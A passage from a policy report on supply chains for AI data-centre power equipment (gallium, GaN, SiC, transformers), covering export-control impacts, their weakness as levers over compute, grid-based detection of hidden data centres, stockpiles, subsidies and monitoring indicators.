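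The second stage assumes that the United States loses the same 39.5% as everyone else outside China. It uses input-output tables, which record what each of 405 American industries buys from the others. The model finds the pattern of production closest to the original that doesn't use more gallium than is available or exceed any industry's capacity. Since only part of the chip industry uses gallium, the model cuts that part first. It also subtracts the higher cost of the metal from the profits of the industries that buy it.

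The estimated loss of US output is $3.1 billion (range $1.7 billion to $8.2 billion), or 0.013% of GDP, if only gallium is cut off, and $3.4 billion (range $1.7 billion to $9.0 billion) if both metals are. Nearly half of the gallium loss falls on chipmakers. Higher prices account for only 6% of the gallium loss, because the metal is cheap compared with the products that need it. The rest comes from goods that manufacturers can't make without it.

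The real loss could be larger or smaller than the model's estimate, which depends on several assumptions. The model treats all forms of gallium as interchangeable, although a chip factory cannot use unrefined metal. It leaves out the foreign-made devices that Americans might no longer be able to buy. It also assumes that industries further down the chain cannot switch to a different technology. The USGS has since applied economic modelling to a much wider set of minerals in *Methodology and technical input for the 2025 U.S. List of Critical Minerals* (Nassar, Pineault and colleagues, 2025).

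### Where the model and the outcome differ

| | Model of a complete one-year cut | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Gallium price outside China | About 2.6 times the old price | About 4.7 times in Europe by late 2025 |
| Gallium use | 39.5% lower | Reported US use slightly higher in 2025 |
| Extra primary gallium from outside China | 46% of previous use there | None in 2025 |
| Germanium price outside China | Up 26% | Up 400% by late 2025 |

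The outcome does not refute the $3.1 billion estimate, because China never carried out the cut the model describes. The formal ban covered only the United States, and American buyers could still get gallium from other countries. In any case, a loss of 0.013% of GDP would be too small to notice in national statistics.

Parts of the model were tested, though, and its supply side proved inaccurate. Primary output outside China did not rise in 2025, despite the high price. The USGS's pessimistic case was closer to reality on this point. It gives producers outside China less spare capacity, which runs out once China has withheld 41% of its exports.

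Germanium shows a mistake in how the model treats stocks. In the model, owners sell enough of their stocks to prevent any shortage when China's exports fall by up to 58%. Wachtmeister reports that exports of wrought germanium, one of the traded forms, fell by 60%, only slightly more, yet the price rose fivefold. 观察者网 says that Western companies had been hoarding. Owners who fear a longer cut have good reason to keep their stocks, or even add to them, instead of selling as they do in the model.

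Demand also responded less to price than the model predicted. With an elasticity of −0.53, the 59% rise in the average US import price should have cut gallium use by about 22%, but reported use rose slightly. The USGS had warned that its method might overstate how quickly gallium buyers respond. A weak response makes sense for a converter maker, which has little reason to redesign a product to save a fraction of a cent.

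Because gallium use did not fall, it is unclear how most of the modelled loss could have occurred. The 19 tonnes that American firms used in 2025 cost about $4 million more than they would have at the 2023 import price. The price of imported GaAs wafers also rose, from roughly $675 to $1,090 a kilogram, which adds $46 million if gallium caused the entire increase. A rough upper estimate of the extra cost is therefore about $50 million, less than 2% of the modelled loss. This excludes any chips that companies could not make for lack of wafers, which cannot be counted from these figures.

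### Why Nexperia's chips stopped a car factory in weeks

Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, sells more than 100 billion parts a year, mostly diodes, transistors and simple logic chips that cost a few cents each. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block major decisions at the company, citing fears that its management would move technology and production out of Europe. On 4 October China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. Nexperia made many of its silicon wafers in Germany and Britain but packaged about 70% of its output in China, mainly at a plant in Dongguan, so the ban kept finished chips from leaving the country.

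Honda stopped its car factory in Celaya, Mexico, on 28 October and cut production in the United States and Canada. In November it told investors that the chip shortage would reduce operating profit by about 150 billion yen, or roughly $1 billion. That is a third of what the USGS expected the American economy to lose from a year without Chinese gallium, although company profit and national output are different measures.

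Three quantities explain the difference in speed. A factory stops when

$$S + F < R,$$

where $S$ is the time its own stock lasts, $F$ is the time covered by goods already in the later stages of the supply chain, and $R$ is the time it needs to get an acceptable replacement.

Carmakers keep small stocks of such cheap parts, so $S$ was a matter of weeks. $F$ was close to zero because packaging is the last step before a chip goes to customers. $R$ was much longer because, although other manufacturers sold similar chips, a buyer could not use them until it had tested and approved them in the actual circuit. A carmaker can't finish a $30,000 vehicle if it is missing even a five-cent transistor.

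At the other end of the chain, American consumers hold about nine weeks' supply of gallium metal. Beyond that, the refined metal, trimethylgallium, coated wafers and finished chips already on their way to customers take months to use up. Buyers can also switch suppliers more easily, because gallium of the right purity is the same whoever sells it. A refiner has to test a new batch, but the converter maker doesn't have to redesign anything.

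China's power over Nexperia also had limits. In late October, as foreign customers were losing their supply of chips, the Dutch headquarters stopped sending the Chinese plant in Dongguan the wafers it needed. China started granting exemptions for civilian use in November, and the Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November. Both sides had a reason to settle because each controlled a step that the other needed. Gallium buyers control no comparable step in the gallium supply chain that they could withhold.

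A ban on finished chips would be more dangerous for data centres than another ban on metal. A power-supply manufacturer that uses Innoscience's GaN transistors is in much the same position as Honda was, because it buys a finished part that may take about a year to replace if no alternative design is ready. Server power supplies also contain many ordinary silicon diodes and transistors like those Nexperia makes. Lead times for some of these are already nine to 12 months in 2026, so other suppliers would have few to spare.

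## Compare these inputs with advanced chips as levers over compute

China restricted gallium after the United States restricted AI chips, so each government has now withheld an input the other needs. Chips are a much better lever over compute because restricting them affects AI directly. Restricting gallium, SiC or GaN would mostly hurt other industries, and AI developers could instead use silicon equipment that works almost as well.

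### Scores for five inputs

The table scores five inputs on the four properties that make compute governable: outsiders can detect it, keep others from using it and measure it, and a few suppliers control its supply. The last column adds selectivity, which is high if a restriction would affect AI more than cars, grids, radar or phone chargers.

Each score reflects how useful the input is for observing or limiting compute. Gallium, for example, is easy to weigh but scores low on quantifiability because its weight is a poor guide to computing capacity. The scores are judgements, and another analyst might set some of them one step higher or lower.

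| Input | Detectability | Excludability | Quantifiability | Concentration | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accelerators | High: large clusters need conspicuous buildings | High: ordinary chips are poor replacements | High: each model has a known speed | High: one firm makes nearly all advanced logic | High: AI is their main use |
| GaN devices | Low: tiny parts sealed inside power supplies | Medium: sellers can refuse, but resale is easy | Low: a voltage rating has no fixed link to computing | Medium: one Chinese leader, with rivals elsewhere | Low: most go into phone chargers |
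| SiC substrates | Low: factories cut them up long before a data centre buys the devices | Medium: new suppliers need approval, but big buyers have two | Low: one wafer's switches can serve many kinds of converter | Medium: a few firms, mainly Chinese and American | Low: cars take about 70% of SiC devices |
| Gallium metal | Low: a gigawatt's supply fits in a bottle | Medium: China stopped direct sales, but buyers found other routes | Low: a gigawatt might need 11 kg or 205 kg | High: China makes about 99% | Low: AI converters need about 0.06% of output |
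| Large transformers | High: they stand in visible substations | Medium: hard to smuggle, but a state can move existing ones | Medium: the rating limits a site's power, whatever it is used for | Low: competing makers in several countries | Medium: grids need them too, but makers know each destination |

No power input scores high on more than one property. Gallium supply is highly concentrated, but a supplier can't restrict it for AI alone. Transformers are easy to find but hard to withhold.

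Advanced chips are a good lever over compute partly because so few firms make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need, and that TSMC also dominates advanced packaging. Most leading AI chips can also be traced to the companies that own them, which nobody could do for GaN transistors. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners.

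Chip controls are imperfect despite the high scores. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export rules alone cannot confirm who uses a chip after its sale, detect resale through third countries, or stop a restricted buyer from renting computing power online.

### Which other industries a restriction would hit

Most of the available figures on who buys these devices come from Yole Group, a market research firm. It estimates that consumer products brought in about 70% of GaN power revenue in 2024, according to Compound Semiconductor's *GaN’s stalwart sector Consumer electronics*. Fast chargers accounted for around 90% of that, or about 63% of the whole market.

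Yole expects the consumer share to fall to 53% by 2030. Its revenue forecasts imply that telecoms and infrastructure would then account for about 13%. If that group includes all data-centre sales, and a cut in GaN supply reduced every buyer's purchases by the same percentage, other buyers would lose at least $6.50 worth of GaN for every dollar's worth lost by data centres.

SiC is an even less selective lever. DQIndia's *From EV to AR/VR* reports Yole's forecast of a $10.3 billion device market in 2030, with cars making up about 70% of demand and data centres a $200 million opportunity. If both dollar figures refer to the same year, a supply cutoff would deprive other buyers of about $50 of devices for every $1 that data centres lost.

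AI's share of demand is growing. Semiconductor Today's *Power GaN device market growing at 35% CAGR to $3.5bn in 2031* (2026) lists data centres among the main sources of growth, and Compound Semiconductor's *Power SiC enters the AI age, says Yole* quotes an analyst calling SiC "no longer an automotive-only story". But PCIM expects cars to drive most SiC growth over the next five years.

A general cut in supply might affect AI last, because suppliers would favour customers who pay more. Latitude Media expects data centres to outbid the energy industry for scarce supplies, at least in the short term. GaN transistors are a tiny part of an AI server's cost, so server makers could also outbid companies that make $30 phone chargers.

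A supplier could try to avoid this by licensing each sale, as China does with gallium, but such licences are hard to enforce when the parts are small. If every GaN transistor in EPC's converter were a millimetre thick, the transistors for a gigawatt of these converters would take up about 86 litres, which would fit in the boot of a car. Supplying a gigawatt site with smuggled processors would mean moving about 400,000 NVIDIA B200s.

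Large transformers are different because manufacturers build them to order. A manufacturer could refuse to supply a data centre and still supply a hospital or a town. Refusing works only if the buyer is honest about where the transformer will be used and other manufacturers refuse too.

### Who controls each input

China controls gallium, so an American-led coalition cannot use it against China. The United States and its allies control most of the advanced chip supply chain, which means China cannot cut the United States off from the best accelerators.

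Neither the United States nor China controls the supply of SiC substrates, since Wolfspeed is American and SICC is Chinese. Both countries also make GaN devices, although Innoscience gives China the lead. These inputs would be harder to deny to China than to the United States. Milan Rosina, an analyst at Yole quoted in Compound Semiconductor's *xEV power chip market to hit 145b by 2031*, says China is building "a power-electronics supply chain that answers to no one". Rosina considers China already strong in wafers, packaging and finished systems, and says it is quickly catching up in making chips.

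Gallium has probably affected AI policy more than AI computing. American officials considering tighter chip controls now have to expect that China may respond by cutting off mineral exports. This would hurt radar makers and phone companies, whose complaints could put pressure on Washington even if no data centres were delayed.

### What a cut would leave running

American export rules define restricted chips by their performance. A government could not write a similar rule for a power transistor, because the same part can power an AI processor, a phone charger or a factory robot.

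It could instead limit the total power capacity of AI sites, but such a limit would weaken every year as chips became more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that chip performance per watt improves about 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, a site with the same electrical equipment could do about ten times as much computing after five years. Measuring a site's electricity use also doesn't establish how much computing took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates from tests on NVIDIA's A100 processor that, in the worst case, power readings alone could fail to rule out more hidden operations than the machine's nominal capacity.

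A supply cut also mainly affects capacity that a country has yet to build. Suppose a country has 10 gigawatts of AI computing and plans to add 5 more next year. If it gets no power equipment, it ends the year with about 10 gigawatts instead of 15. Existing sites keep running until parts fail. If 2% of their power supplies failed each year and the owners had no spares, they would lose about 200 megawatts of capacity in the first year.

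Like a ban on power parts, a ban on chip sales leaves existing machines running, but it stops their owners from upgrading. Under a ban on power parts alone, an owner could replace four-year-old processors with new ones that do about 6.5 times as much work per watt. The new racks would need their own power supplies, which could use silicon.

A government needs control of the site to stop machines that are already running. Koopmanschap and Barten note that once chips are in monitored facilities, an operator can cut power to all the chips in a building from a single point. That control requires inspectors and an agreement, and an export ban cannot provide it.

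### Power inputs as a supply-security problem

Most writers on power electronics and gallium want to protect supplies from interruption. Golden, for example, assesses risks to a new kind of switch used in long-distance power transmission, scoring the threat, vulnerability and consequences of each risk out of five and multiplying the three scores. Gallium export restrictions get 100 out of 125, a shortage of SiC substrates gets 64, and a crisis in the Taiwan Strait gets 50. These scores measure danger to grid equipment. AI matters in Golden's argument because data centres need that equipment and a reliable grid.

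CSIS's *From Mine to Microchip* similarly warns that losing 30% of gallium supplies could reduce American output by $602 billion, a figure it attributes to the USGS. That is nearly 200 times the $3.1 billion in the USGS's own 2024 model of a complete one-year supply cut, so it is a poor basis for policy. Securing supplies is worthwhile even without that figure, because protecting a market as small as gallium's is cheap.

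These writers seldom discuss whether governments should use the same inputs to limit AI. The argument against doing so comes mainly from research on verification. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) recommends tracking chips because they are more specialised than electricity. Inspectors who tracked electricity would have to examine many activities unrelated to AI. The argument applies even more strongly to gallium and GaN, which have wide civilian and military uses and are much harder to detect.

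Past supply cuts also suggest that buyers adapt, which may make a supplier's next cut less effective. CSIS's *Mineral Demands for Resilient Semiconductor Supply Chains* calls export restrictions "a blunt tool" and cites the case of neon, a gas used in chipmaking lasers. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 cut off as much as 40 to 50% of world supply. Chipmakers drew on reserves and changed their processes to use less neon, and within a year the price was almost back to its earlier level. When China stopped rare-earth exports to Japan in 2010, Japan set aside $1.2 billion for recycling, stockpiles, alternative materials and stakes in foreign mines.

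### Electrical equipment as evidence of undeclared data centres

Other researchers want to use electricity to find computing that a developer has hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, five of which include monitoring power consumption. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that electricity data is less sensitive than most intelligence, so governments could share it more readily. Unusually high consumption would lead to an in-person inspection.

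Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 processors. Cooling equipment is the most distinctive feature. An image classifier they cite found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Power use alone is less conclusive, even for large sites, because cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also run day and night.

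*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) argues that utilities could find much smaller sites. Developers might split a training run among hundreds of buildings, each with only 16 H100s. With cooling, each site would use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes, which practically rules out using an ordinary house. Only about 943,000 of the 5.9 million US commercial buildings average more than 25 kilowatts, and most of those use far less at night. In one sample of buildings averaging at least 50 kilowatts, only 0.8% had demand as steady as an AI site's.

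Utilities have done similar work before. In British Columbia, illegal cannabis growers were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours a year by the early 2010s. The utility BC Hydro compared the power entering each part of its network with the total on customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that a typical growing site used 20 to 40 kilowatts, about as much as 16 H100s.

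A developer could hide its processors behind a larger customer's meter. Parshall assumes somebody would notice unless the host used at least five times as much power as the hidden site. Finishing a very large training run of 10<sup>27</sup> operations within two years would take about 20,000 H100s and 32 megawatts. If the chips were all in one place, only about fifty industrial sites in the United States would be large enough to conceal them, and inspectors could visit every one. Smaller sites have many more possible hosts. In many of Parshall's scenarios, checking them would take about as many inspections as the US workplace safety agency already carries out, roughly 30,000 a year.

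Power readings may also help inspectors identify what a known site is doing. In simulations by Kimpson, Baker and Graham (*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, 2026), a meter outside the operator's control could usually detect large training runs from the regular rhythm of their power use.

This approach needs honest utilities. A government running a secret project could falsify the records or generate its own electricity, and Parshall's analysis leaves out off-grid power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* notes that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts and that some naval reactors could supply that much. Grid monitoring is therefore better at catching private developers than governments.

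This is still the most promising use of power infrastructure in AI governance, because it does not require anyone to withhold anything. It relies on substations, meters and cooling plants, so SiC, GaN and gallium hardly matter to it.

### Power inputs as a second layer behind chips

Governments could in theory also restrict power equipment in case their chip controls fail, but this idea has no developed literature. None of the categories in Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison restricts power equipment. The closest category, export controls on chips other than AI chips, appears in only one of the eight proposals. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* briefly mentions the option of using export controls and energy policy to keep AI hardware in cooperative countries.

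The best argument for adding a second layer of controls, on power converters, is that processors obtained despite chip controls still need power. If a state got accelerators through resellers or built its own, restrictions on converters could still limit how many it could run. The case is strongest if China and the United States agree to limit AI together, because they and their allies could deny other states almost every advanced chip, SiC device and GaN device.

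How much a second restriction helps depends on how much computing it prevents. Suppose chip controls block 90% of the computing a state wants. If a restriction on power parts then blocked half of the rest, the state would get 5% of what it wanted instead of 10%. If it blocked only a twentieth of the rest, the state would get 9.5%.

The smaller effect is more likely. A state with 400,000 smuggled B200s, enough for a one-gigawatt site, could keep alternating current and use silicon power supplies if it could not buy any SiC or GaN. It would probably lose a few per cent of its computing. Even a 5% loss is equivalent to 20,000 processors, so customs officers could achieve as much by intercepting one more processor in twenty. The state might also lose up to a year if it had no silicon design ready.

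The loss could be greater in the densest racks, where silicon converters may not fit. But a state that has to smuggle its processors is unlikely to get NVIDIA's newest complete racks anyway.

Other industries would bear most of the cost of restricting power semiconductors. Sellers cannot reliably tell which SiC or GaN devices will end up in an AI server, so an effective ban would have to cover carmakers, charger makers and grid companies in the target state. To block the silicon alternative as well, governments would have to restrict IGBTs, which many electric cars use. Compound Semiconductor reports that sales of IGBT modules for electric and hybrid cars alone will reach almost $7 billion by 2031.

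Suppliers would have strong reasons to cheat on the ban. Semiconductor Today's *Power SiC faces overcapacity downturn until 2027–2028* (2025) reports that upstream SiC plants were running at about 50% of capacity in 2025, and firms with this much idle capacity want more customers. A single country that stayed out of the ban could probably supply all the SiC that a few large AI sites need.

The target state could also retaliate, as China did with gallium, or switch permanently to a rival supplier. In 2019 Japan restricted exports of hydrogen fluoride, a chemical used in chipmaking, to South Korea. According to CSIS, South Korean chipmakers largely avoided harm by using domestic supplies and other imports, but the country became much more dependent on China. A ban on Western SiC could similarly send customers to SICC.

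Withholding large transformers would hurt a new AI site more, because silicon cannot replace them. It would also hurt the target country's ordinary electricity supply. But a determined government could take transformers from a smelter or steelworks for the AI site. A ban on finished 800-volt power racks would be more selective, since hardly anyone except an AI data centre would buy one. But it would do the target country little harm, because today's AI racks also run on alternating current.

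## Choose a response

Withholding gallium, GaN or SiC would do little to limit another country's AI, but protecting one's own supply is fairly cheap. The best protection depends on the problem. A small warehouse can hold a years-long supply of gallium for power converters, but stockpiling is a poor way to deal with slow deliveries of custom-built transformers.

| Problem | Where it applies | Remedy | Main weakness |
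|---|---|---|---|
| One state can withhold a material that builders need in small amounts | Gallium for power converters | A stock | Useless without the later production steps |
| One country dominates production for years | Gallium for all uses, GaN devices | New capacity elsewhere | Low prices can close it |
| A manufacturer has approved only one part | GaN and SiC devices in power supplies | A second approved source | Takes engineering time before any cut |
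| Equipment takes years to arrive | Transformers, gas turbines | Early orders and standard designs | Speculative orders lengthen the queue |

### How large a stock has to be

A stock only has to last until replacement supplies arrive. The amount needed is

$$Q = (d - f)\,T,$$

where $d$ is annual use, $f$ is the annual supply that continues during the cut, and $T$ is the number of years until replacements arrive. The United States uses about 19 tonnes of gallium a year. If all its imports stopped and new supplies took two years to arrive, it would need 38 tonnes. That would cost about $60 million at AlCircle's January price of $1,572 a kilogram.

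The National Defense Stockpile, the older of two US stockpiles, may not help data centres. Congress created it in 1939, and by law it can serve only national defence, not economic purposes, as the legal blog Inside Government Contracts (2026) explains. A radar maker would therefore have a much better claim on its metal than a maker of server power supplies.

Project Vault, launched in 2026, is a critical minerals stockpile for civilian manufacturers. The Export-Import Bank of the United States (EXIM), a federal lender, has approved a loan of up to $10 billion for it. EXIM's *What is Project Vault and the U.S. Strategic Critical Minerals Reserve?* describes it as an independently run partnership between manufacturers and private investors. According to Bloomberg's *Trump Launches $12 Billion Minerals Stockpile to Counter China*, participants include Google and GE Vernova, which makes transformers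 and gas turbines.

Project Vault has started to spend money. *Project Vault Moves from Concept to Execution* (Baskaran, 2026) reports that the trading companies Glencore and Mercuria are committing $1 billion to buy and store minerals. In October, *US Project Vault readies $1B loan blitz for industry* (Jamasmie, 2026) reported that the project was preparing loans to help manufacturers secure materials. But EXIM's description names no metals or tonnages, so a maker of GaN chips can't tell from it how much gallium to count on.

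Other governments are at an earlier stage. In June, Japan and Canada were exploring a stockpile of gallium and graphite (Francis 2026, *Canada and Japan Exploring Critical Minerals Stockpile*). Australia's Critical Minerals Strategic Reserve is helping to pay for the Wagerup gallium plant.

American defence contractors object that a large public buyer will compete with them for scarce metal. MiningMX's *US mineral stockpile could drive up prices, defence firms warn* (2026) quotes their trade association urging the government to "proceed with caution", while EXIM calls the project a "shock absorber". Their concern is reasonable for gallium, because a purchase of ten tonnes would exceed all the primary gallium produced outside China in 2025. The government could avoid most of this competition by buying slowly or by waiting to buy from the new plants.

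It should also decide in advance when to release the metal. Western companies reportedly hoarded germanium when China restricted it, and a public stock that officials are afraid to use would be no better.

### A stock of gallium against a subsidised plant

Suppose developers add 50 gigawatts of AI computing a year for five years, and converter makers receive no new gallium in that time. The converter makers would need 2.75 tonnes at the best estimate of 11 kilograms per gigawatt, or about 51 tonnes in the worst case of 205 kilograms per gigawatt.

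By September 2026, gallium outside China reportedly cost nine to ten times as much as before the controls, which implies a price of up to about $2,400 a kilogram. Because the price is uncertain, the table uses both this figure and the January average.

| Five-year stock | Gallium | Cost at $1,572 per kg | Cost at $2,400 per kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI power converters, best estimate | 2.75 tonnes | $4.3 million | $6.6 million |
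| AI power converters, worst case | 51 tonnes | $81 million | $123 million |
| All US gallium consumption | 95 tonnes | $149 million | $228 million |

By comparison, Semiconductor Today puts the US government's investment in the Wagerup plant at about $174 million, which is 40 times the cost of the smallest stock at the January price. Australia has also committed nearly A$70 million, and Japan is investing too.

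The Gramercy refinery in Louisiana has received even more. Mathur (2026) reports that its owner, Atlantic Alumina, has raised $800 million this year, half of it from the US Department of War, which had announced only $150 million in January. The plan is to produce 50 tonnes of gallium a year, so the public money comes to $8 million per tonne of annual output. Most of that probably shouldn't count as the price of gallium, because the money is also reviving the country's only operating alumina refinery.

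A stock is the cheaper way to protect AI power converters, but a plant makes more sense for the whole economy. In one year at full output, Wagerup would produce more gallium than the United States uses in five. A 95-tonne stock would also be hard to buy, since it equals about six months of Chinese exports at the October 2025 rate. A purchase that large would push the price well above either figure in the table. Governments could buy a few tonnes now for converter makers and rely on the new plants for radar, phones and lasers.

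### Metal is only the first step

A stock of primary gallium is useless without refining and film growth. CSIS counted only one American company that refines gallium to high purity, so a US stock of primary metal would depend on that company. This is a reason to store gallium in more than one form.

Purified metal is the easiest addition because it takes up no more room than primary metal and doesn't degrade in storage. A government could pay a chemical company to hold extra trimethylgallium, sell the oldest material to regular customers and replace what it sells. This avoids leaving a large store of flammable material unused.

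At an assumed $500 each, the 170,000 coated wafers needed for one year of construction would cost $85 million, about 20 times as much as a five-year supply of metal. A three-month supply of wafers would cost about $21 million and give other manufacturers some time to increase film growth.

None of this replaces finished transistors, the kind of part that was missing when Honda's factory stopped. EPC's converter for AI servers uses eight GaN transistors per kilowatt. Assuming each transistor costs $2, a company that builds a gigawatt a year could pay its power-supply makers $16 million, or about 0.14% of the cost of the site, to hold a year's supply. That stock would cover the year the makers might need to switch to another transistor.

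### New gallium plants need a guaranteed price

Wagerup is the most advanced example of public funding for gallium. Export Finance Australia's *Albanese Government supports Wagerup critical mineral project* (2026) describes it as a priority under a minerals agreement that the United States and Australia signed in 2025. Japan participates through a joint venture between the trading company Sojitz and JOGMEC, a state body that secures metals and energy, according to the law firm that advised the venture (Clayton Utz, 2026).

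Mathur reports that Atlantic Alumina has built a pilot facility at Gramercy and expected its first gallium in autumn 2026. ElementUSA, the company behind Louisiana's gallium and scandium demonstration plant, has also won $67 million with the Colorado School of Mines for a rare-earth plant in the state, according to Semiconductor Today's *ElementUSA and Colorado School of Mines awarded $67m by DOE*.

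METLEN announced in 2025 that it would spend €295.5 million on bauxite, alumina and gallium production in Greece. EU law sets a 2030 target that no single outside country should supply more than 65% of the bloc's needs for any strategic raw material, including gallium. METLEN's gallium would help only if European firms bought it. So far, its announced customers are a Japanese chemical company and a US technology company, which has contracted for about 25% of the output, according to Semiconductor Today's *Greece-based METLEN signs long-term commercial gallium supply agreement*.

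The economist Ian Lange's warning that oversupply would crash such a small market deserves a calculation. If buyers' demand has elasticity $e$ (ignoring its minus sign) and new plants add a share $a$ to existing supply, the new price $P'$ is

$$\frac{P'}{P} = (1+a)^{-1/e},$$

where $P$ is the old price. The four plants with published tonnages would add about 28%. With the US Geological Survey's elasticity of 0.53, the price would fall by 37%. Gallium use hardly responded to higher prices in 2025, so the true elasticity may be lower. At 0.2 the fall would be 71%. Both results assume that other producers neither cut output nor raise it, although China has 700 tonnes of unused capacity. Lange's concern is therefore reasonable even if only some of the new plants open.

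In *Press conference launching gallium project*, Australian Minister for Resources Madeleine King predicts that the Wagerup plant will "become more economic as time goes on and the supply goes up". The plant's costs may well fall with experience, but more supply would also lower the price it receives for its gallium.

A purchase guarantee deals with this directly. Suppose a government promises a plant at least $600 a kilogram and pays the difference only when the market price is lower. If the price returned to $277, the average for US imports in 2021, the guarantee would cost about $32 million a year for 100 tonnes. A guarantee for only the 19 tonnes the United States uses would cost about $6 million.

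Current agreements provide part of this protection. *US, Australia to support Alcoa’s gallium plant development in Western Australia* describes non-binding terms from October 2025 under which each government or company that funds Wagerup would receive gallium in proportion to its investment. That would guarantee the plant customers, but it would protect the plant's income only if the final contracts also fix a price. CSIS proposes subsidising the higher prices that Western producers need, so that they can win long-term contracts against cheaper Chinese metal.

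### Subsidies for SiC and GaN factories

Governments have spent more on SiC factories than on gallium. In May 2024 the European Commission approved €2 billion of Italian aid for the STMicroelectronics plant in Catania. In December 2023 Japan's economy ministry offered ROHM and Toshiba up to ¥129.4 billion, a third of the cost of their planned factories for SiC and silicon power chips. The conditional US loan of $1.5 billion to Wolfspeed is mainly meant to rescue the company.

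The European and Japanese governments made these decisions when they expected much faster growth in electric cars. A glut followed, and another subsidised SiC factory would make it harder for existing ones to survive. More orders would help them more, and a government could encourage these by, for example, paying buyers part of the extra cost of non-Chinese substrates.

The case for factory subsidies is stronger for GaN, because Innoscience's lead comes largely from its scale. ChinaTalk suggests using the CHIPS Act, the 2022 US law that subsidises chip factories, to speed up production on 300-millimetre wafers at Texas Instruments and Infineon. It also recommends modest funding, much less than a factory would need, for open reference designs that combine GaN transistors with Western controllers and sensors. Factory subsidies don't secure raw materials, though, and CSIS criticises the CHIPS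 Act for including no support for mineral supplies.

### Tariffs and bans on Chinese power chips

The United States raised its tariff on Chinese semiconductors from 25% to 50% in January 2025, but that is too low to remove China's price advantage in GaN. If a Western transistor costs $2 and Innoscience's costs $1, a 50% tariff raises the Chinese price to $1.50, and a 100% tariff would be needed to make the prices equal. The tariff also doesn't cover chips that enter the country inside a finished power supply, and neither does the US patent ban on Innoscience.

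A complete ban would cost data-centre builders very little. Paying $1 more for each of eight transistors per kilowatt would add $8 million to the cost of a gigawatt site, less than 0.1% of the total. The increase would matter much more to makers of cheap phone chargers.

The greater danger of a ban is a shortage, because Innoscience may make nearly half of the world's GaN power devices and its competitors could not replace them quickly. Some buyers would switch to silicon chips, which are already scarce. ChinaTalk warns that a ban might also hurt the Western firms it was meant to help, because STMicroelectronics and onsemi use Innoscience's factories. ChinaTalk's goal is to keep at least one strong allied supplier in the market alongside Innoscience.

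Advance notice of a tariff would reduce the risk of a shortage. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative announced a further tariff on Chinese chips but set it at zero until June 2027. Such a delay gives buyers time to approve other parts and gives manufacturers a reason to expand before the cost rises. It can also encourage buyers to hoard Chinese chips before the deadline, so raising the tariff in small steps would probably work better than one large increase.

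### Second sources, capacity contracts and early orders

A buyer can arrange a second source without any change in government policy, as Infineon has done for SiC wafers. A data-centre company could require its power-supply makers to test one design with Innoscience transistors and another with Western ones. The two sets of transistors need to come from different factories, not just different brands. Governments could make such tests a condition of public loans.

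Multi-year capacity contracts help when factories are full, as Infineon's are for AI power chips. The buyer usually commits to a minimum purchase or pays a deposit, which gives the chipmaker enough confidence to expand. But the deposit is at risk if the chipmaker fails. In 2023 Renesas paid Wolfspeed a $2 billion deposit for a ten-year supply of SiC wafers. Wolfspeed went bankrupt two years later, and Renesas received shares and other securities in the reorganised company. A large contract with one weak supplier can be riskier than smaller contracts with two suppliers.

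Ordering transformers early is worth the money even if the project might fail. A 100-megawatt site can run about 40,000 NVIDIA B200s, which would earn roughly $5.8 million a day at October rental prices. Assuming the main transformer costs $5 million, losing the full price would cost the developer less than one day of rental income. The developer would normally risk only a deposit.

This is sensible for each developer but can make the queue longer for everyone. Standard designs reduce the harm. If ten sites use the same voltages and ratings, a transformer for a cancelled project can go to another site, whereas a custom unit might not fit anywhere else. NVIDIA's repeatable 20-megawatt blocks could make such transfers easier if developers choose the same grid voltage.

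### How China secures its own supply

China is protecting the whole chain, from ore to chips. It imports much of the bauxite that supplies its gallium. Funaiole and colleagues report that Guinea supplied 56% of China's bauxite imports in 2022. Chinese state-owned companies had overseen construction of a railway there from the Boké mining region to the port of Dapilon.

China's 2021 five-year plan made GaN and SiC priorities, and the science ministry started a programme for them. According to ChinaTalk, state-backed funds have given Innoscience more than twice its total gross losses since 2021. Such support does not always work. China began subsidising LED makers heavily in 2008, and subsidies reached 85% of revenue at some firms. By 2014, overproduction and poor quality had forced the government to scale back the subsidies.

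Stopping bauxite exports to China to limit its gallium production would mainly hurt the aluminium industry, which is worth nearly 200 times as much as gallium. Australia and Guinea would also lose their largest customer. CSIS reports that 97% of Australia's bauxite exports and 81.5% of Guinea's went to China in 2022. China could respond by giving gallium recovery priority at the refineries that still had ore, since it now recovers only a small part of the gallium in its bauxite.

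## Decide what to track and how to read it

A government that wants early warning of a supply cut has to track four levels of the supply chain: metal and substrates, devices, converters and grid equipment, and finished sites. Data on gallium metal is fairly good, although much of it requires a subscription. The figures that matter most for AI, such as how many processors are waiting for power, are held by companies or do not exist.

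### What to measure at each level

| Level | Indicator and unit | Source and frequency | Who can see it | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metal | Export licences granted, in tonnes by destination | China's commerce ministry; no regular release | The ministry, exporters and their customers | Applications that officials leave unanswered |
| Metal | Chinese gallium exports, in kilograms by destination | Chinese customs, monthly | Anyone | The final user, if the metal passes through a third country |
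| Metal | Price gap between Europe and China, in dollars per kilogram | Price-reporting firms, twice a week in Europe | Mostly subscribers | Contract prices and quantities sold |
| Metal | Stocks, in weeks of use | USGS, yearly, for US consumers; a commercial firm, monthly, for Chinese producers | Anyone for the US figure, subscribers for the Chinese one | Traders' and governments' stocks |
| Substrates | Use of SiC factories, in percent of capacity | Company reports, quarterly | Anyone, for listed companies | Wafers that fail a buyer's tests |
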